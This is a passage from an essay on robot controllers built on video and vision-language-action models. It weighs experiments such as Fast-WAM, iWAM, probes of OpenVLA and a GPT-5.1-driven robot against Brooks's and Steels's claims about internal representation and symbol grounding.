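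*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly with controllers built on a video generator. Two versions imagined future video before or while choosing their actions. A third, Fast-WAM, learned to predict video during training but did not predict it when running, and a fourth never learned to predict video. On RoboTwin, the two that imagined the future succeeded in 90.6% and 91.3% of attempts, Fast-WAM in 91.8%, and the one without video training in 83.8%. Fast-WAM also chose its actions more than four times as fast as earlier controllers that imagine the future.

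But its training had included thousands of demonstrations in both tidy and randomly altered scenes. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, tested the same idea on tasks and settings absent from the controllers' training. On the standard LIBERO tasks, a Fast-WAM controller succeeded in 96.9% of attempts, and a controller that generated a future image and then chose actions to reach it succeeded in 97.9%. On three unfamiliar simulated tasks, the Fast-WAM controller succeeded in 9.2% of attempts and the other in 96.7%. With a real robot, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. The Fast-WAM controller sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right object after missing it once.

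Kapoor and colleagues' own controller, iWAM, runs the video model only once and never produces a picture, but its training links the activity in that single pass to a particular future. In simulation, its success rate came close to that of the controller that generates images, with about a sixth of the delay. This is evidence against explaining the gap by the many extra steps of computation that a network gets when it generates an image. Information about one specific outcome seems to be what helps in unfamiliar settings, and it need not take the form of a picture.

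Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Without Seeing*, add that the information has to be relevant to action. They let the action network read a video model's activity at positions reserved for future frames, without generating the frames. This raised success on the altered LIBERO tasks from 53.6% to 58.5%. When they also trained part of the video model to register the changes that the robot's actions cause, success reached 76.7%. That training alone raised it only to 54.8%.

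*PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports a gain of 11.8 points over the reactive policy π<sub>0.5</sub> on the longest RoboTwin tasks in altered scenes, from 67.4% to 79.2%. Besides having a predictive world model, PLaW-VLA receives earlier camera images as well as the current one, and it had extra training on video. When the researchers removed only the world model and kept the robot data the same, the difference was 3.6 points on altered LIBERO tasks and 0.2 on standard ones.

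The same experiments show that a controller can use predictions without needing them. Blocking all the predicted future states in the finished controller reduced its success on standard LIBERO from 97.4% to 93.1%, so the controller uses them. But a controller that never received the predictions, although it still learned to make them, scored 96.9%, so it had learned to do nearly as well without using them.

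These controllers have internal representations in Haugeland's sense when they run, because a predicted outcome stands in for something the sensors cannot yet detect. The controllers can do familiar tasks without these predictions, but in unfamiliar surroundings the predictions helped a great deal, at least for controllers built on video models. This result weakens the bold claim that skilled movement needs no internal representation. It does not weaken Steels's version of the claim, because none of the predictions is a symbol.

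### Looking for predictions inside OpenVLA

A model that only learned to copy demonstrations might still contain predictive information. Richens and colleagues' theorem guarantees this only for agents competent at a wide range of goals, so the question remains open for any particular robot. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for predictive information in OpenVLA, which has 7 billion weights and no separate world model.

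They ran the model on 400 recorded LIBERO episodes and averaged its activity over the patches of each image. Predicting the next image would be too easy, since it looks almost the same as the current one, so the probes had to predict the *change*:

Δe = e<sub>t+K</sub> − e<sub>t</sub>

Here e<sub>t</sub> is the average of the numbers that encode the image at step t, before the main network processes them, and K is 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. On one group of tasks, the best probe's R² was 0.18 for a single step and 0.67 for 30 steps. On the longest tasks, it was 0.09 and 0.52. The more distant future was easier to predict because changes over one step are mostly noise. Probes on the middle layers gave better results than probes on the late ones.

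Molinari and colleagues used three baselines. Probes given the network's activity did better than probes given only the encoded image, on every group of tasks and at every distance. Probes trained on randomly shuffled answers could not predict anything. In an early version of OpenVLA with less training, probes given the activity sometimes did no better than those given the image, which suggests that the information builds up during training. However, the advantage was smaller in versions trained further on LIBERO itself.

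The first baseline is weaker than it looks because averaging over an image's patches discards much of the information about where things are. Later layers mix information between patches, so their average may describe the present scene better, and the probe could predict the coming change from that description. Many of the best probes also received the encoded image along with the activity, so they had more information than the baseline. The results show that OpenVLA contains information useful for prediction, but not that the model itself makes predictions.

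They also do not show that OpenVLA uses the information. Because of the averaging, Molinari and colleagues could not alter a predicted change and see whether the robot acted differently.

### Written reasoning before acting

Some vision-language-action models write a few sentences about the task before moving the robot. These sentences are symbolic representations in the full sense, but, like some robots' "inner speech", they might not affect what the robot does.

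*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tests whether a robot's written reasoning affects its movements. The experimenters swapped the names of objects in the instruction, so that the robot tended to do the wrong task. They then left the faulty instruction in place but replaced the robot's reasoning with the reasoning it produces for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, so the robot's movements depend on the content of that reasoning.

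The 47.8-point effect comes from LIBERO-Goal, a group of tasks that all have the same objects in the same layout, so only language can identify the task the person wants. Corrupting the reasoning did less damage in other groups. The experiment shows that written reasoning can control a robot, but not that robots do better with it than without it, because correct reasoning mainly restored information that a correct instruction would have supplied.

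Producing text can hinder a robot's fine control. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VisualThink-VLA* that irrelevant text can interfere with the choice of movements, and that generating text word by word is too slow for a robot that has to respond to changes. Their controller replaces the text with compact visual evidence, which cut delays from several seconds to less than one and gave the highest success rate on most of their benchmarks. *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) alternates written steps with generated images to guide long tasks. It warns that the images can become outdated when the surroundings change, a problem to which Brooks's remedy of continuing to sense the world also applies.

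Written reasoning seems more useful when an object goes out of sight. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) connected a small wheeled robot to GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in November 2025. The model had not been trained to control a body. The robot had to find a toy penguin and touch it. In each cycle, the model received a new camera image, all the earlier images and everything it had written so far. It then wrote a few sentences and chose one command, such as driving forward for two seconds or turning left by ten degrees.

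In one run, the toy penguin was slightly to the left when the robot drove forward 60 cm, and the penguin disappeared from view. The model wrote that the penguin must now be off to the left and turned the robot 25 degrees, which brought it back into view. A reactive controller could not have done this reliably, because the image without the penguin didn't show which way to turn. Later, a turn of eight degrees was too small to bring the penguin back into view, and the model started driving the robot towards a different penguin in the background.

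The robot touched a penguin in four of five attempts and fully succeeded in knocking one over in two of five. Both samples are small. The run clearly shows a stored record guiding behaviour towards something absent, but it does not show whether the record had to be in words. Spinelli and Martins did not try removing either the stored text or the stored images, and the model might have been able to work out from the images alone that the penguin was on the left.

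### Words that come from people

Steels wanted robots to develop their own symbols, whereas a vision-language-action model gets its words from people. But training links those words to camera images and movements, which doesn't happen in a program that merely contains the token "box". If a robot using the model follows the instruction "put the red block in the bowl" in an unfamiliar room, "red block" has the sort of link to the world that Steels meant by grounding.

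GPT-5.1 is a harder case, because its links between words and pictures came from material that people collected, and it had never moved anything. Spinelli and Martins think their results challenge the view that physical understanding requires a body. A defender of that view could reply that the model learned from the records of people who have bodies, so its grounding is second-hand. Still, once the model was driving the robot, the words "penguin" and "left" helped steer it towards a real toy. Second-hand grounding seems good enough for simple tasks of this kind.

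Steels's standards allow a robot to borrow words from people. Children do not invent their first language, and the robot dog AIBO learned "ball" and "Smiley" from a person. But the agents in his language games could also adjust their words and categories after each failure. The weights of a standard vision-language-action model do not change while the robot is working, so if the robot picks up the wrong block and its user corrects it, the correction has no lasting effect unless the system stores it or engineers retrain the model.

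A robot that learned its words from human text is as useful as any other for testing Steels's claim that higher cognition needs representations. But it cannot be used to test his further idea that internal symbols grow out of communication between agents, because people had already invented the words and agreed on what they mean.
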